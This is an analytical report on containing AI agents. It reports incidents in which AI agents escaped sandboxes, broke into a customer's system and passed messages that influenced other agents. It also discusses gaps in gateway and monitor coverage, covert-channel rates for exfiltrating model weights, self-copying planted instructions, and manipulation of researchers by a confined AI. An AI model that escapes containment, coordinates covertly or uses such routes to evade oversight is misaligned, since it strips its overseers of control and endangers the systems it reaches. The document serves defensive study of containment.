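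**The host machine and the monitor work correctly.** *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from tests with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Such a machine has too many features that could contain flaws, including its display. Operators can remove the features a task does not need and put a second, independent barrier around the machine. The guarantees that Hempel and colleagues give for KAIROS do not cover sandbox escapes or covert channels.

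It is hard to list every path from an agent to the system it runs on, even when one person designed that system. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) presents a gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. In the paper's first version, Son claimed that the gateway checked all 123 paths, but has since withdrawn that claim. A rebuilt test program counts 59 paths, of which the gateway checks 43 (73%).

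| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Unchecked, no check needed according to Son | Unchecked, reaches a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

Of the 16 unchecked paths, five only read information, such as the list of available tools, and five touch no protected resource. The other six store or retrieve data, or send or receive messages, and Son plans to add checks to them later. These six are the ones that matter for unmonitored compute, because an agent that can message another program unchecked may be able to have that program do work for it. Without the ten paths that Son considers safe, the gateway covers 43 of 49 paths, or 88%.

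Son can still defend a narrower claim about agents confined to the system's WebAssembly sandbox, which runs programs in a restricted format. All six gaps are in the interface for ordinary programs. Sandboxed agents use the other interface, where every function that can change something passes through the gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is stricter because it also covers reading. A query that changes nothing can still give an agent information if another program controls the answer.

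A request can also pass through a checkpoint that wrongly approves it. Son's gateway uses a small language model to judge whether each tool call looks dangerous. In a test with 101 calls, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, its fixed rules stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. The design therefore depends on the model, but Anderson's third requirement is that a checkpoint can be tested completely, and nobody can do that for a model with billions of parameters. The kernel around the model is also a lot to analyse, at about 194,000 lines of code.

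*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design with a much smaller trusted part. The agent works in a sandbox called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through an agreed set of tools. With each tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects a contract. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, and may send a passport only to the consulate. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but the agent does that, and checking it is much easier.

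Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every possible agent, including a malicious one, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock work, the tools behave as described, and the agent has no other way out. The parties could write a clause that allows model calls only to one logged service. But if the Airlock had a forgotten connection, the theorem would no longer apply, and nothing in the proofs would reveal the problem. The agent may also have a separate model find the proofs. That model has to run inside the same isolation, or the safeguard itself would give the agent access to an unmonitored model.

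### One organisation's computers

A company that wants the same assurance for all its computers must know every service, connection and way of starting an agent, and keep that knowledge up to date as staff make changes. The products its developers use do little to help with this.

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof logs, and looked for their counterparts in today's agents. Only 11 were present with their protection intact, 40 existed in a weaker or different form, and 65 were missing. They then tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). Sixteen behaved as predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two that had been classed as missing existed in a weak form. They chose these 25 because the documentation left the answer unclear, so the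 results are weak evidence of how accurate the other classifications are.

Two of the weaknesses directly affect routes to a model. The products check access tool by tool rather than across the whole process, so a limit on one tool does not apply to the others. They also do not reliably control background tasks, which can keep running after the agent reports that they have stopped. A company can make up for both weaknesses outside the product. The operating system can apply file and network limits to every process, as in Khan's tests on Linux, and staff can shut down the whole sandbox to be sure a task has ended.

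AgentKernel, the operating layer that Zou and colleagues propose, would build in this control from the start. All traffic between agents and models, tools or outside services would have to pass through it, so an agent would have no other way to reach a model. Each agent would also have a cryptographic identity that records who built it, what code it runs and who authorised it. With those records, a gateway could recognise that a build job came from the login-test agent and apply that agent's limits.

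Zou and colleagues support their proposal with a security analysis and a comparison with existing products. A company that adopted AgentKernel would still have to make sure that no agent runs outside it. Agent frameworks connect to AgentKernel through adapters, so staff would have to connect every framework they use through an adapter and block all others. A single script that called a model without going through AgentKernel would restore the parallel access.

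The company will probably never have a complete list of its services, but it can make omissions less dangerous by also applying default deny inside its own network. The forgotten build server then cannot reach the second provider, and its builds fail until somebody asks for access, so the omission gets noticed. The company has to review only the connections it has permitted, which its firewalls already list. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended this approach, which they called fail-safe defaults.

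This works less well for services that every machine needs, such as address lookup, package downloads and logging. Staff tend to permit them everywhere without asking what they connect to. OpenAI's agents got out through one such service in May and July, and through another in September. A company should therefore examine its most widely shared services first.

Employees' own phones and laptops remain outside the graph, as do suppliers' systems. An agent that can email a supplier can indirectly use whatever the supplier's agents can do with the email. A company can therefore control most routes from agents on machines it manages, and check the result against its network logs, but it cannot prove that its list of routes is complete.

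### All models anywhere

Nobody could control access to every model in the world. That would require every provider to identify who or what was calling its models, everyone who owned a capable computer to declare the models on it, and every country to enforce both rules. The second requirement can no longer be met, because nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

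Some operators also leave their machines open by mistake. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, whom Willison quotes, the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in. The customer only had to require a login to fix this, but OpenAI could not have made that change for them.

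An agent's overseers do not need to control every model. An agent on the company's machines has to cross the company's boundary to reach any outside model, so blocking the routes at the boundary works no matter how many models are outside it.

A company can control an agent's routes to a model only while the model's weights stay inside the company. If the model fully escaped, every route would start from a machine outside the company and bypass its checkpoints. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which remains hypothetical, from breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened.

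### What a slow channel can carry

No working boundary is completely closed. An agent has to return its results to someone, and its activity may have side effects that another program can observe. Sourbut notes that attackers sometimes breach even air-gapped machines, which are supposed to have no network access. Where overseers cannot remove a channel, they can try to limit how much information it carries.

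Suppose they have limited a channel to 1 bit per second. A day has 86,400 seconds and a byte has 8 bits, so the channel carries

86,400 ÷ 8 = 10,800 bytes, or 10.8 kB a day.

That is about 1,800 words of English, enough for several short messages. Model weights of 500 GB, a plausible size for a large model, contain 4 trillion bits. Sending them at one bit per second would take about 127,000 years.

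| What the channel carries | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An access key | 50 bytes | 7 minutes | 0.4 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| A 600-token answer | 2.4 kB | 5.3 hours | 19 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A small model | 4 GB | 1,000 years | 1 year | 9 hours |
| A large model | 500 GB | 127,000 years | 127 years | 46 days |

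A strict limit therefore protects the weights very well. It also makes an outside model nearly useless for long work, because at 1 bit per second each token takes about half a minute to arrive. A time limit on the session helps further, because the channel can pass at most 450 bytes in one hour.

The same limit barely protects short secrets. Under the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, covert channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. But a key leaks in minutes at that rate, and the answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit. Overseers have to keep such secrets from the agent, for example by having the gateway hold the keys, and they have to replace any key that might have leaked.

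Limits also have to apply to the combined rate of all agents. If 10,000 agents each had a channel of 1 bit per second and coordinated perfectly, they could send the 500 GB of weights in under 13 years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut that to about three years. To make sending the full 500 GB take at least ten years, overseers would have to keep the combined rate below about 12,700 bits per second.

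Ordinary work needs high-bandwidth connections. A single permitted connection for code or documents can carry millions of bits per second, so an agent with access to the weights might not need a covert channel to send them out. A company can cap total outgoing traffic most strictly on the machines that store the weights, because little legitimate traffic has to leave them.

Calculations like these don't measure how a message affects the person who reads it. The LessWrong essay *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* argues that each new channel between a confined AI and its researchers is a risk, because the AI might use it to manipulate them into letting it out. Whether a channel is worth having depends on how much the researchers learn from it, how capable the AI is and how secure its confinement is. Even a slow channel can carry a short, persuasive message, so no one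 should be able to open the boundary alone.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments about containment. He starts from a discouraging record, which includes previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and incidents at Anthropic and Google. Outside investigators also keep finding traces of more agent activity on public websites.

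This record may reflect weak sandboxes rather than a flaw in the idea of sandboxing. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable software could have escaped in much the same way. He thinks the July break-in surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure than they were. If he is right, the incident shows what can happen with a weak sandbox but leaves open what a strong one could do. OpenAI's loosely restricted package service is consistent with his view. The Trail of Bits result is harder to attribute to an unusually weak sandbox, because many operators rely on the kind of virtual machine that failed.

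Green also argues that two behaviors seen in AI models together supply what a computer worm needs, and this argument would apply even to much stronger sandboxes. First, the messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other changed what the recipients did, even though each agent had its own sandbox. Second, OpenAI's alignment team has separately released evidence that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves. Nobody has yet seen such a worm spread outside a test, but personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, could spread one through email, chat and shared documents.

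OpenAI could remove Artifactory from its research systems, but removing an assistant's access to email would leave it of little use. A sandbox around each assistant would limit the damage to its own machine and accounts, but messages would still get through. Overseers would have to check the messages or restrict what an assistant may do after reading one from a stranger.

People who rely more on monitoring would watch the channels that must stay open. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a Windows on Theory post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, claims that detection matters more than prevention. Barak wrote it well before the 2026 incidents and described its six points as deliberately unhedged. For personal agents, detection would mean looking for the same instructions in many mailboxes. It can also reveal a route missing from the company's graph.

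But a monitor can read only what passes through a point that records it, so monitoring needs many of the same checkpoints as prevention. It also needs people to act on what it finds, and OpenAI's staff failed to do that in June.

Others think the main problem lies in the agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the AI safety community as seeing the incidents largely as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. They look for a middle ground between this view and the cybersecurity community's. Unlike any checkpoint, alignment protects even the routes that nobody has found, because an agent that does not want to leave its task would ignore a forgotten build server. Alignment would also still work after a full escape.

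Even frontier companies cannot guarantee aligned behaviour in every situation, according to the expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), who said that such behaviour is difficult both to define and to enforce. Companies also cannot tell in advance which situations will lead to misaligned behaviour, so they cannot limit sandboxing to those situations.

Anthropic argues that containment may become more important even if alignment improves, because the risk from an agent depends on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times more damage, the expected harm would be ten times higher. Restricting what an agent can reach is the most direct way to limit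 that damage.
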